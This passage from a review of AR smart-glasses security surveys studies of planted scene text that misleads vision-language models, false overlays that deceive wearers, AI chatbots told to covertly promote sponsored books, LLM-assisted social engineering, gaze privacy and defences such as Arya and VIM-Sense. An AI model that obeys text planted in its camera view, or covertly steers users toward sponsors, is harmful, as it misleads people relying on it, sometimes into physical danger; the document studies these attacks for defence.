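The average success rate over all models and tasks is about 27%. Li and colleagues report highest success rates of 96% in edited images and 60% in real rooms. These are apparently averages over several tasks, since some models gave the false answer every time on a single task. Nearly all their percentages are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on only 26 photographs.

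When asked for the exit, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet never gave the false answer, while Qwen3-VL-235B always did. When asked about safety, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet gave the false answer in 62% of cases. Larger models were often more vulnerable, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that better reasoning does not necessarily protect a model. Larger models may also be better at reading the text, which a model must do before it can follow it. This would fit the finding that the attack's success rate for Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% when the text was 1 m away to 29% at 2.5 m. All 12 models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may be different now.

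Text in a scene can mislead a model without containing an instruction. A note reading "salt" on a sugar jar may make a model call the sugar salt. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading words in the scene lowered accuracy by 26% on average. An assistant can't ignore all text, because people want it to read signs and labels. It would have to recognise which text is addressed to it and which is false, and recognising false text is hard even for people.

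Li and colleagues measured the models' answers but not how wearers acted on them. A sighted person who is told the ground is flat can still see the stairs, but the people who would benefit most from such an assistant are often the least able to check its answers. Sight does not fully protect wearers either, because the researchers also tried text that sighted people would be unlikely to notice or understand.

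### Copied, new and altered objects

An overlay can be false in different ways, however it reaches the display. Wang and colleagues study *virtual-physical confusion*, in which a person mistakes a virtual object for a physical one, or a virtual change to an object for one of its real properties. They asked 12 researchers in computer security, AR or both to invent three attack scenarios each and discuss them in workshops. Of the 36 scenarios, 29 fell into four types.

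| Type | Everyday example | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an object that is already there | A virtual apple lies among the real ones, and someone reaches for it | 3 |
| New object | A virtual "Closed" sign hangs in the doorway of an open shop | 14 |
| Object that looks like a different kind of thing | Virtual flowers make a rubbish bin look like a flower pot | 2 |
| Object with a false property | A virtual stain makes a clean shirt look dirty | 10 |

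The definitions compare what the wearer perceives with what is there. For each object *o* that the wearer perceives, let π(*o*) be the physical object behind it, or ∅ if there is none. The copied apple and the shop sign are *injected* objects, for which

π(*o*) = ∅

The bin and the shirt are *altered* objects, which have something physical behind them. For the bin, the perceived type is wrong:

type(*o*) ≠ type(π(*o*))

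For the shirt, the type is right, but an attribute such as its colour or condition is wrong.

The numbers in the table reflect what the experts thought of and may be a poor guide to what attackers would do. Wang and colleagues had also given the experts three examples beforehand, including virtual fruit that hides the real fruit on a table. More importantly, the scheme has no category for a physical object that the wearer no longer perceives at all. For example, a passthrough headset could remove a step or a cable on the floor from view.

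### Four tests on Apple Vision Pro

Wang and colleagues built one attack of each type for Apple's Vision Pro and tested them on 26 people aged 20 to 38, recruited through a university mailing list. Nineteen of them had used AR or VR no more than five times. The researchers told participants they were evaluating applications that help with everyday tasks. Each person did all four tasks in a session of about 25 minutes and learned about the attacks only at the end.

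| Task | False content | What counted as success | People affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model from blocks | Three virtual copies of real blocks, which start a 10-second advertisement on contact | Touching a copy | 26 (100%) |
| Tidying a desk | A bin that looks like a flower pot, a cup like a pen holder and a document tray like a fruit basket | Giving up on the step that needs the object | Bin 22 (85%), cup 17 (65%), tray 7 (27%) |
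| Choosing between two products | Logos, patterns and slogans on identical goods | A choice or explanation that reflects the overlay | 22 or 23 for each pair (85–88%) |
| Walking between the tables | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | Walking around at least one of them | 23 (88%) |

The paper reports an overall success rate of 85% to 100%, but that range depends on generous counting. Some people touched a virtual block out of curiosity or to check it, while 22 people, or 85%, mistook at least one virtual block for a real one. In the desk task, the best of the three disguises succeeded 85% of the time, and the average was 59%. The T-shirt attack was meant to sell the more expensive Nike shirt. The logos influenced 22 people, of whom 19 favoured the Nike shirt and the other three presumably preferred the one marked "Abibas". The attack therefore worked as intended on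 19 of 26 people, or 73%, and none of them was spending real money.

The study had no comparison group without false content. Wang and colleagues argue that the normal result is obvious, since nobody gives up on a bin in plain sight or walks around an empty patch of floor. This is convincing for those two tasks. For the products, they assume that people would otherwise choose each of two identical items about half the time. But the prices differed, so most people would probably have taken the cheaper item without the overlays. The overlays may therefore have had a larger effect than the comparison with 50% suggests.

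The sample is also too small to rank the attacks. If 22 of 26 people fall for an attack, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The results therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that the most successful attacks were the hardest to detect. In the questionnaires, participants found the product and walking tasks more plausible than the other two (about 5.5 against 4.3 out of 7) and less demanding. But the attacks in those tasks succeeded 85% to 88% of the time, barely more than the 85% of people who gave up on the bin or took a copied block for a real one. The results support the weaker claim that an attack can work without making the task feel strange or difficult.

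An even smaller test gave a similar result for false labels. In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) had three people wearing a Quest 3 headset steer a toy car through a miniature city, where an overlay changed the word "hospital" on a building to "hotel". When asked to go to the hotel, two of the three drove to the hospital without noticing the change.

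All these tests used passthrough headsets, which can draw opaque objects with convincing shadows. On see-through glasses, the copied blocks would be slightly transparent and probably easier to spot. Wang and colleagues also placed the copies by hand, whereas real malicious code would have to scan the blocks and position the copies automatically, perhaps with visible errors.

### Recognising an object as virtual

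Only three of the 23 people who walked around the obstacles believed the obstacles were real. The other 20, 77% of all participants, knew they were virtual and walked around them anyway. The paper sometimes gives this figure as 88%, but that includes the three who were mistaken.

This is the study's central result, and it sounds more irrational than it is. One participant explained that the virtual object might be hiding something real underneath. In a passthrough headset, that is quite possible. Suppose a detour takes 2 seconds, and tripping over a hidden object would cost 5 minutes of pain and delay. The detour is then worthwhile if the chance of a hidden object is greater than

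2 / 300 ≈ 0.7%

Others said they avoided the obstacles without thinking, or because it was easy. An attacker could exploit all of these motives to steer people, for instance away from a shop entrance. The experiment doesn't show that people would take a long or dangerous detour, such as stepping into traffic, to avoid something they knew was virtual.

In the other tasks, recognising the overlay failed to help for different reasons. Eleven people could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual, but they concluded that the whole flower pot was virtual and never considered that a real object might be under it. One person still saw the document tray as a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit was not real. Several people knew that a product's pattern was virtual but still chose the product partly because they liked the pattern. One said that even a fake pattern gave a psychological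 boost.

To find the bin in the desk task, people needed to know what was under the flowers, so a label reading only "this is virtual" would not have solved the problem.

Touch was the most reliable way to tell virtual objects from physical ones, and 16 participants described using it. But touch comes too late when contact triggers the attack, as with the blocks, and the wearer can't touch a sign across the street. Visual signs such as shadows and edges worked less well, partly because the headset's cameras made real objects look slightly artificial too. Looking for differences also took deliberate effort, and one participant said staying suspicious of everything soon became tiring.

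### Why nobody suspected an attacker

At first, none of the 26 participants thought the advertisements were an attack. Seven thought they were a bug, seven thought they were a deliberate part of the experiment, one thought the application was funded by advertising, and one thought a sponsor was playing a joke. The paper doesn't list what the other ten thought. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are unaware that someone might attack them through AR. One participant said they had no idea before the experiment that such systems could carry security risks.

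The laboratory setting probably explains much of this result. The seven participants who thought the advertisements were part of the experiment were right. Participants had signed a consent form, an experimenter walked beside them, and the researchers had asked them to evaluate applications, which invites people to look for bugs. To them, a hostile stranger was the least likely explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cover story may have encouraged harmless explanations.

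In a 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues, 21 people wore a Quest 2 headset with an extra camera and looked at a real computer monitor. In one task, they had to click as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. When the headset drew a green box in front of the monitor while the real box was still red, 15 of the 21 clicked. Without overlays, nobody had clicked early in 168 trials.

The virtual box was slightly transparent and misaligned with the real one, so a false overlay doesn't need to be realistic to work when people are in a hurry. But not everyone who clicked was deceived about what was real. One participant, who had hesitated, said she didn't know whether she was supposed to follow the monitor or the new box. The researchers had deliberately given no instructions about virtual content, and some people assumed it was there to help them.

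Unexpected overlays also slowed people down when the overlays were correct. When a virtual green box appeared together with the real one, 14 of 21 people reacted much more slowly than usual. The slowdown seems to have carried over to trials without overlays. In the four such trials in that round, 39% of clicks were unusually slow, compared with 6% in the round before. One of the four came before any overlay had appeared, but in the next one, which followed two trials with overlays, nearly half of the participants were markedly slower. Some of the delay came from surprise and caution, which a badly designed overlay could also cause even if it was not meant to deceive.

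Cheng and colleagues have interview data for 20 of the participants. Fourteen first took the overlays for glitches, ten guessed the overlays were part of the study, and some gave both explanations at different times. One reasoned that the researchers would have stopped the experiment if something had gone wrong. Some participants knew the researchers personally. Cheng and colleagues point out that this could have made them more trusting, or more suspicious if they knew the group works on security.

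Trust in the experimenter explains why people weren't suspicious better than it explains how they behaved. A person reaching for a block believes it is real because it looks real, whatever they think of the researchers. Two people in the 2023 study worked out its full purpose, and the overlays still affected them. Trust could have made people either more or less likely to avoid the obstacles. Those who felt safe in the researchers' room had less reason to fear a hidden hazard, but they may also have gone around the boxes because they thought the task required it.

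A better test would be to warn half the participants beforehand that one of the applications might be malicious. If the warned participants avoided the false blocks and found the bin, educating users could help a lot. If they only became slower and more anxious, the problem would lie more in what people can see than in what they expect.

### Replacing the whole view

One experiment comes close to this test but uses a different kind of deception. In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) replaced the entire camera image of a passthrough headset, rather than adding an object to it. They showed a three-dimensional reconstruction of the same room, made beforehand, and later switched back to the camera image. They timed the switch for when people's attention was elsewhere, because people tend to miss changes then.

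None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the software manipulating what they saw in the reconstruction. Participants still could not detect the switch when the researchers told them about the manipulation and repeated the procedure, so knowing that something was wrong was not enough, at least for this deception. The sample was small, so as many as one in seven people might notice the first switch.

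The switch matters because software can change a reconstruction far more freely than a live camera image. VR developers use redirected walking to let people explore large virtual worlds in small rooms. The software rotates the virtual scene slightly more or less than the person turns their head, so they walk in a different direction from the one they see. If the scene turns 10% more than the head, someone who sees themselves turn 90 degrees has turned only about 82 degrees (90 / 1.1). After walking 5 m, they are about 70 cm to the side of where they think they are. Wombacher and colleagues present their method as a way to bring such techniques to AR, where an attacker could use redirected walking to lead someone towards a staircase.

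A reconstruction also goes out of date at once. If a child walks into the room after the switch, the wearer will not see the child unless the software adds them. See-through glasses can't replace the view in this way.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports anyone deliberately deceiving a wearer with a false overlay outside a laboratory. The closest examples in Cheng and colleagues' paper are injuries and deaths among people playing games such as Pokémon Go, which places virtual creatures in real surroundings. Nobody intended to harm these players, so the cases show that AR content can lead people into danger, but not how often attackers would try to use it that way.

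Few people own a device that could display a convincing false object, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are difficult. Misleading text in a room can also affect glasses without a display, which are far more common, because the text only has to reach the model through the camera. If deliberate attacks on wearers become common soon, they may well begin with a printed sign. Such attacks would be hard to recognise afterwards, because a wearer who went the wrong way would probably assume the assistant had made an ordinary mistake.

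## Persuasion, advertising and the data the glasses collect

An overlay can steer a wearer without showing anything false. Suppose a shopper wants chickpeas, and their glasses outline one brand and correctly label it organic. That brand's maker pays the glasses company for each sale, so the glasses don't show that the can next to it costs half as much.

### The sensing and persuasion loop

Glasses that adapt what they show work in a feedback loop. An eye tracker records where the wearer looks, a camera records the surroundings, and a microphone records what the wearer says to a companion. A model uses these recordings to estimate what the wearer is thinking. Someone who looks at a can, then at its price, then at the can again is probably interested but finds it expensive. The software then selects a suitable overlay, such as a discount notice, records whether the can goes into the basket,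 and uses the result to improve its next estimate.

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AiGet, a research system that tries to help wearers by offering a short piece of information when they glance at a product, a poster or an unfamiliar place. AiGet decides what to offer by weighing how useful the information is likely to be against how disruptive the interruption would be.

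Very little would have to change for such a system to serve an advertiser. Let u be the value of a message to the wearer, p the probability that the wearer buys the product after seeing it, and r what the glasses company earns from the sale. The software could rank messages by

u + w · p · r

where w is the weight it gives to the company's income. Suppose that pointing out the cheaper can is worth 50 cents to the shopper and earns nothing. Mentioning that the other can is organic is worth 10 cents to the shopper, leads to a purchase 30% of the time and earns $2 per sale. If w is 0, the scores are 0.50 and 0.10, and the shopper learns about the cheaper can. If w is 1, the second message scores 0.10 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.70 and wins. Both messages are true, and the shopper can't see w.

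The recorded responses also let the software estimate p separately for each person. If a shopper has bought after six of ten discount notices but only one of ten remarks about organic farming, the software will mention the price first. A poster in the shop shows everyone the same words and doesn't record how they respond.

### Four displays in a supermarket

Dong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on AI-driven Visualisation Techniques on Decision Making*, compared four displays, each of which takes over more of a decision than the one before. Eight postgraduates wore a headset that played a 360-degree video of a supermarket with the displays drawn over it. They saw all four displays in each of six situations, then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table shows the average ranks for two of the situations.

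| Display | What it shows when a product is out of stock | Rank, product out of stock | Rank, comparing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Icons for similar products | 3.13 | 1.13 |
| Nudge | Overlapping icons that compare the substitutes | 2.88 | 2.63 |
| Recommend | The substitutes ranked, with percentages and colours | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| Instruct | The best substitute, highlighted | 3.00 | 3.63 |

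All eight participants ranked Recommend first when a product was out of stock and Inform first when the shop had moved its aisles. They seemed to want plain facts for familiar tasks and more guidance for unexpected choices. The differences were not significant for a fire drill or an urgent phone call.

The study was exploratory, and its participants chose between displays rather than products, so it can't show whether any of the displays would change what people buy.

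The interviews were more informative about autonomy. One participant found Nudge too controlling. Another feared that people who got used to Nudge and Recommend would come to prefer Instruct. A third liked Inform because the AI interfered so little, but wondered "whether the ranking is influenced by manufacturers' advertising fees".

That worry is justified, because even the mildest display selects and orders facts. If a shop stocks 30 kinds of chickpeas and the glasses show icons for five, they have ruled out 25 before the shopper starts to choose. Instruct takes over more of the decision, but the shopper can tell that it is an instruction. Piumsomboon (2026), a co-author of the supermarket study, warns in the design framework *Self++* that helpful assistance can drift into covert persuasion and argues that users must be able to contest and override it. A shopper would need to know about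 the other 25 products to contest the selection of five.

### Invented scenarios and measured reactions

Much of the research on manipulative advertising in extended reality consists of hypothetical scenarios. DBusiness' *Study* lists five mechanisms that Abraham Mhaidli and Florian Schaub of the University of Michigan identified using such scenarios: misleading people about what a product is like to use, inducing artificial emotions, targeting people when they are vulnerable, manipulating emotions through extreme personalisation, and distorting reality. In one scenario, a political advertisement makes the economy appear to be booming by hiding signs of poverty from the wearer. The researchers said most of these harms were still far off because the technology was limited.

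Rosenberg (2026) gives further examples in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*. A sports fan might see a passer-by wearing their team's jersey with an advertisement for a nearby bar on it, while other people in the street see something else. A virtual salesperson could draw out a customer's doubts in conversation and answer each one. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment, so its scenarios show what to test but not how often the methods would work.

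Deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, get people to do things they did not intend, such as buying something or giving away data. Research on them has the same gap. Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, tried to move beyond hypothetical cases by measuring reactions. In their study, 74 people in the United States watched 13 two-minute videos of a walk through a German city, edited to look like the view through AR glasses. One video had only useful overlays, such as directions and the weather. Each of the others added a deceptive design to a restaurant, a pedestrian's shoes or a person. One used a countdown to press the viewer to buy the shoes, and another covered a woman's face with a lock until the viewer paid for a "pro version".

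All 12 deceptive versions made people less comfortable and less willing to use such glasses. Average intention to use them was 4.67 out of 7 with the useful overlays alone and between 3.14 and 3.64 with the four types of deceptive design. People reacted especially strongly when the glasses covered the face or put the shoes in a shopping cart without permission.

These results show that people dislike manipulation they can see, but not whether it works, because nobody could buy anything. A method that people don't notice might get good ratings, since they would have nothing to object to.

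An earlier experiment did record behaviour. In *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 15 people hurried through a virtual maze built to imitate a street seen through AR glasses. On the way, they answered six questions about whether they would share personal details such as their phone number or grades, while a bright light or a lamp post hid the key words. They answered yes in 64 of 90 cases (71.1%).

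The researchers take this as a sign that the design worked. But they didn't ask anyone the same questions in plain view, so some or all of the 64 answers may have had nothing to do with the hidden words. People in a hurry might have pressed yes anyway, and those who said yes more often did finish sooner.

In another part of the experiment, which had a proper comparison, participants found significantly more notices when the controller in the hand nearer the notice vibrated than when the other one did. Vibration can therefore turn people towards something or away from it, such as away from a rival's shop.

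### How much a persuasive assistant changes choices

The best measurements of commercial persuasion by AI come from text chats without AR. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

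The last column of the table shows the share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
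| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing the sponsored books first made little difference, but active persuasion led people to choose them at nearly three times the search engine's rate. The labels did not significantly reduce this effect. People were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, even when the chatbots promoted sponsored books, so comfort and satisfaction ratings are a poor test for manipulation.

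Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had wanted to keep a book still did, possibly because an unfamiliar novel can be a good choice even if a sponsor promoted it. People might react differently if the sponsored product were a loan or a medicine.

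The results suggest that in AR, what an assistant says about a product may matter more than where it puts the product. But Salvi and colleagues did not test highlights on real shelves, which may attract far more attention than first place in a row of book covers.

### AR help for someone who manipulates others

In two AR experiments, the wearer manipulated another person. The glasses captured that person's face and voice, and a language model combined these with what the person had made public online, then suggested what the wearer could say to win their trust.

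*On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 60 people took turns as manipulator and target in staged social situations. Some conversations took place without help, some with AR and a language model, and some with a fuller system that also planned the conversation. After talking to someone who used the full system, 93.3% said they would open a photo link from that person, and 85% said they would answer a phone call.

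These are statements of intent, and the researchers report them only for the full system. Many people would answer a call from someone they had just had a pleasant chat with, so the figures need to be compared with those from ordinary conversation. The trust figures are also hard to compare, because 26.7% of participants gave the other person the highest rating before the conversation, while 76.7% gave one of the two highest ratings afterwards.

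*PhySE*, a follow-up by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports average ratings of the conversation of 3.03 out of 5 without help, 4.13 with AR and a language model, and 4.83 with an improved full system. Removing either of the full system's two main components lowered the rating to 2.93 or 3.00. It is odd that AR with a language model rated lower with one of these components than with neither, and no higher than having no help. The ratings may depend partly on something else, such as what participants knew about each version.

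The follow-up may not be independent evidence either. Both papers describe 60 participants (28 men and 32 women) aged 23 to 62, with an average age of 34, so the participants were probably the same people.

Neither experiment shows that AR added anything to the language model's advice, because neither tested the model without AR. A fair test would give some wearers the full AR system and others suggestions through an earphone, based only on the conversation. AR could plausibly help by recognising a stranger's face. Two Harvard students showed that outside facial recognition software can identify strangers in footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026).

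### Why gaze reveals more than clicks

A click records a decision, whereas gaze also records what led up to it. A shopper who clicks on one of five cans on a website leaves one record. If the same shopper spends 20 seconds at a real shelf, an eye tracker that takes 60 readings a second collects 1,200. The readings show which cans the shopper considered, how often they looked back at the price and which can they almost took. A persuasive system needs to detect this hesitation. People also can't control every glance the way they can control a click.

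The camera makes the readings more revealing, because it shows what the wearer was looking at. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) cites research that used eye movements to identify people and to infer their gender, health, stress, body mass index and sexual preference. Such inferences depend on what a person sees. Someone wearing the glasses all day would see many more scenes that allow them than a participant in a laboratory test, though under less controlled conditions.

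Bozkir and colleagues asked people in the United States and Germany about uses of this data. In each country, 48 people first rated whether various uses sounded beneficial or harmful. Another 525 then judged scenarios that varied in what the system inferred, who received the data, how long it was kept and whether the device was a phone or a pair of glasses.

People were less comfortable with inferences about their identity or sexual preference than about their alertness or stress. They were more comfortable when the use benefited them and less comfortable when other people could see the data. Germans were more concerned than Americans. There was no detectable difference between phones and glasses. Storage time had no consistent effect, although people often preferred short storage.

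The survey measured opinions about imagined situations, and people who say they are concerned may still accept the default settings of glasses they have just bought. The results also depend on people knowing what gaze can reveal. Participants learned this from the scenarios, but buyers probably would not learn it from a shop assistant.

### The case for personalisation

The same data can make glasses much more useful. Ericsson's *AI-powered smart glasses* reports interviews with 45 users in the United States, the United Kingdom and China, who wanted glasses that see what they see, remember their preferences and offer help before they ask, but worried about what data the glasses collect and who receives it. Most of them were early adopters, and Ericsson, which makes network equipment, would benefit if glasses sent more data.

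The case for collecting this data is strongest for accessibility. A shopper who can't read a label needs a camera to read it, and an assistant that remembers their peanut allergy can warn them without being asked each time. Someone who can't use their hands can use gaze instead of touch. A person with memory problems might benefit from something like EgoLife, a research project described in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* that combines long recordings of daily life with software for finding past episodes.

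Some of this help needs very little stored data. To work out which can the wearer is asking about, the software needs the last second or so of gaze data, which it could then delete. Remembering an allergy requires storing one fact. But learning which sales pitch works on a particular person requires a long record of their reactions, and most wearers would lose little if the company were not allowed to keep one.

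However, an assistant also needs a record of the user's reactions to learn when its help is unwelcome. If a cook dismisses every tip while holding a hot pan, the assistant should remember that. An advertiser could use the same record to work out when the cook is too busy to think carefully, so limits on storing the record would have to come with limits on how it is used.

### People nearby

Bystanders get few of these benefits and have no settings to change. On Meta's glasses, a small white light shows them when the wearer is taking a photo or video. But in a study by the German organisation HateAid, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

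On newer models, the light stays off when the wearer asks the AI about something in view, even though the camera takes a picture to answer the question. Biometric Update's *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* reports Meta's explanation that the picture is for the AI and does not go into the wearer's gallery. This makes sense if the light warns only of pictures the wearer will keep, but it doesn't help a bystander who objects to having their picture analysed.

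Meta disabled the cameras on thousands of glasses after detecting that their owners had covered, damaged or removed the light. The company says this affected fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses it has sold.

More people can also see footage from the glasses than the wearer or the person filmed expects. In February, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at a Kenyan company hired by Meta had viewed footage of people undressing and of credit card details while labelling material for AI training, according to Forbes India's *Why Meta’s Ray-Ban smart glasses are causing a privacy scandal*. Meta says human review is essential for training and the data is anonymised, but whistleblowers said faces were blurred inconsistently. Britain's privacy regulator demanded an explanation.

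In May, the French regulator CNIL warned that smart glasses could make almost invisible surveillance normal, as tportal's *Hoćemo li zbog privatnosti i baterija ostati bez pametnih naočala u Europi* reports. In the United States, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta how it had tested cases where bystanders can't see the light or the light stays off, according to Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026). The senators also wrote that owners may be able to keep their data out of AI training, while the people they film may have no such choice.

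Facial recognition would make matters worse by letting the wearer identify passers-by. In June, WIRED magazine found parts of an unreleased system, known inside Meta as NameTag, in the company's public phone app. NameTag compares faces with data stored on the wearer's phone and reports a match. Meta has not launched it and says its current AI features don't recognise faces.

On 1 December, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, warned that glasses that identify people, sort them by physical traits or read their emotions could fall under the EU's AI Act, which bans some such uses and regulates others. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain had asked for a common European approach. The five governments accepted that the glasses have legitimate uses,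 particularly for people with visual impairments, but objected that they often collect data about people who did not choose to use them.

EU member states are also backing changes to privacy law that could make it easier to train AI on such recordings. Soares reports that their text drops an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. Even that right would have helped only people who knew about the recording. In June, tportal reported that more than 120,000 people had downloaded an app that warns of nearby smart glasses.

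## Defences against misleading overlays

Defences can act at several stages before anyone acts on a false label. Suppose a headset is about to mark a jar of peanut sauce "sesame". The operating system could stop the application from drawing there, or attach the application's name to the label. Other software could compare the finished view with the plain camera image. The headset could delay an action that depends on the label, and the cook could look at the jar without overlays. Researchers have built and tested some of these defences, mostly in simulated scenes or on recorded images, but have only proposed the others.

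### Permission to draw

An app store can review an application before anyone installs it, but deception is hard to detect this way because the deceptive applications that Wang and colleagues tested on the Vision Pro used the same drawing functions as legitimate ones. They therefore also suggest write permissions for individual objects, which would confine each component of an application to what it has declared. A component that collects usage statistics would not need permission to draw, so it could not put a false label on the jar even if it contained malicious code. The component that labels food does need permission, so this defence would not stop it from labelling food incorrectly.

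The operating system can also restrict where an application draws. In *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (2017), Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues present Arya, a prototype that checks every virtual object before it reaches the display. Each rule has a condition and an action, for example:

*If a virtual object covers a road sign or a pedestrian, make the object fully transparent.*

Suppose a navigation application places an arrow in front of a stop sign. Arya has the arrow's shape and position because it draws the arrow, and a recogniser supplies the sign's position. If the two overlap from the driver's viewpoint, Arya removes the arrow. It repeats this check for every frame because the car's movement may bring the arrow in front of the sign.

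When several rules apply to one object, Arya satisfies all of them. If one limits the object's opacity to 50% and another to 30%, Arya uses 30%. All actions make objects less intrusive, so rules cannot conflict, and a badly written rule cannot add anything to the view, though it can remove something useful. For example, if the system counts a warning box as covering the pedestrian inside it, the rule above hides the warning.

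The checks are fast. With 500 objects that all broke the road-sign rule in every frame, the display slowed from 51.4 to 49.0 frames a second. With 48 objects and seven rules, the slowdown was negligible. However, these tests left out the hardest step, which is recognising the objects. Lebeck and colleagues used simulated scenes in which they had already labelled the signs and people, whereas on a real street the software has to recognise a sign before it can apply the rule. If rain or low sun prevents this, the arrow stays, and the rule fails just when the sign is already hard to see. A more sensitive recogniser would miss fewer signs, but it would also remove useful overlays when it mistook a red shop sign for a stop sign. In *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality*, a ten-year retrospective, the group behind Arya writes that multiple challenges remain.

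Arya also controls when and where objects appear, but not their content. Its rules would not stop a false "free parking" sign beside the road or the word "sesame" on a jar.

### Marks of origin

*Provenance* is a record of which application or person produced a piece of content. The operating system is best placed to keep this record because every request to draw passes through it. Wang and colleagues propose tagging every object in view as physical or generated by an application.

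A mark can be entirely correct when the content is false, as the four possible causes of the "sesame" label show:

| Cause of the false label | What a correct mark shows | Why the cook may still believe the label |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system misreads the jar | The kitchen application | The cook chose this application and trusts it |
| A component of the application is malicious | The application, or the component if it has its own mark | The cook has probably never heard of the component |
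| Another person adds the label to a shared scene | That person's account | The account may belong to a friend and be under someone else's control |
| A note on the jar misleads the model | The kitchen application | The mark doesn't reveal that the model relied on the note |

Marks are more useful to someone investigating afterwards who wants to remove the source. They also help a wearer tell a stranger's additions to a shared scene from the system's own directions. But many of Wang's participants acted on overlays they already knew were virtual, so a mark reading "virtual" would not have changed their behaviour much.

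Visible marks on everything would also add clutter and make AR less immersive. Wang and colleagues suggest clear marks for work and fewer for entertainment, and 18 of their 26 participants favoured an approach that depends on the situation.

### Checking whether an overlay hides something important

Arya needs a list of protected objects in advance, but whether an object matters can depend on where it is. A stop sign matters at a junction and not when it is for sale in a shop. Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, therefore have a vision-language model look at the unaltered camera image and name the object that most needs attention. A detector and a segmentation model find the object's pixels. The software then compares the camera image with the augmented one to see which pixels the overlay has changed. If K is the set of pixels that belong to the object and V the set that the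 overlay covers, the system reports an obstruction when

|K ∩ V| ≥ 0.25 · |K|

where the bars stand for the number of pixels. If a stop sign fills 4,000 pixels and an arrow hides 1,200 of them, the share is 30%, and the phone makes the arrow more transparent. The weakness of a fixed share is that some parts of a sign matter more than others. Covering the word "not" on a "do not enter" sign hides far less than a quarter of it and reverses its meaning.

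On 306 pairs of images, ViDDAR was 92.2% accurate when GPT-4o named the important object and 93.1% accurate when the researchers named it. Choosing the object therefore caused few errors, though each picture contained only one important object. Accuracy fell to 81.0% when GPT-4o also judged whether the overlay covered the object, so counting pixels worked better than asking the model.

ViDDAR responded to an obstruction in 533 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 m. This figure excludes the time the model takes to name the important object, typically more than six seconds, and the user has to start that step by hand. The software then searches every image for the objects on its list. It can find a new stop sign if "stop sign" is already on the list, but it can't respond to an overlay covering an unlisted hazard until the model runs again.

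### VIM-Sense and changes of meaning

An overlay can change what a sign means while covering very little of it. For example, a mirrored 3 drawn over the number on a motorway sign turns exit 3 into exit 8. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) classifies such attacks by what they change (a character, a phrase or a pattern without text) and by whether they replace information, hide it or add something wrong. It excludes hiding or adding a single character, because one character rarely means anything by itself, which leaves seven types. The researchers built a detector for these called VIM-Sense.

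| Attack | Example | Correct decisions by VIM-Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a character | Exit 3 becomes exit 8 | 85.9% |
| Replace a phrase | "Traces of nuts" becomes "traces of milk" | 95.2% |
| Hide a phrase | A white patch covers the 30 on a speed limit sign | 86.2% |
| Add a phrase | Text beside a no-parking sign invites people to park | 92.5% |
| Replace a pattern | The arrow on a one-way sign points the other way | 92.5% |
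| Hide a pattern | A patch covers an electricity warning symbol | 91.5% |
| Add a pattern | A false U-turn sign appears at the roadside | 77.4% |

The dataset has 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. Each pair has one video with the overlay and one without. In 241 pairs the overlay is an attack, and in 211 it is harmless. The researchers made many harmless overlays resemble attacks. In the food example, the harmless version changes "traces of nuts" to "nut ingredients", which keeps the warning. They filmed 145 pairs in real places with a Quest 3 and the other 307 from pictures on a monitor, including some AI-generated pictures. When 26 people reviewed samples, their average agreement with the labels was 4.53 out of 5.

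VIM-Sense first runs text recognition on both images. It then sends the images to GPT-4o with a prompt containing the recognised words and instructions to describe the real scene, describe the virtual content and explain how that content affects the scene's information. After completing these steps, the model decides, yes or no, whether the overlay could mislead, distract or harm someone.

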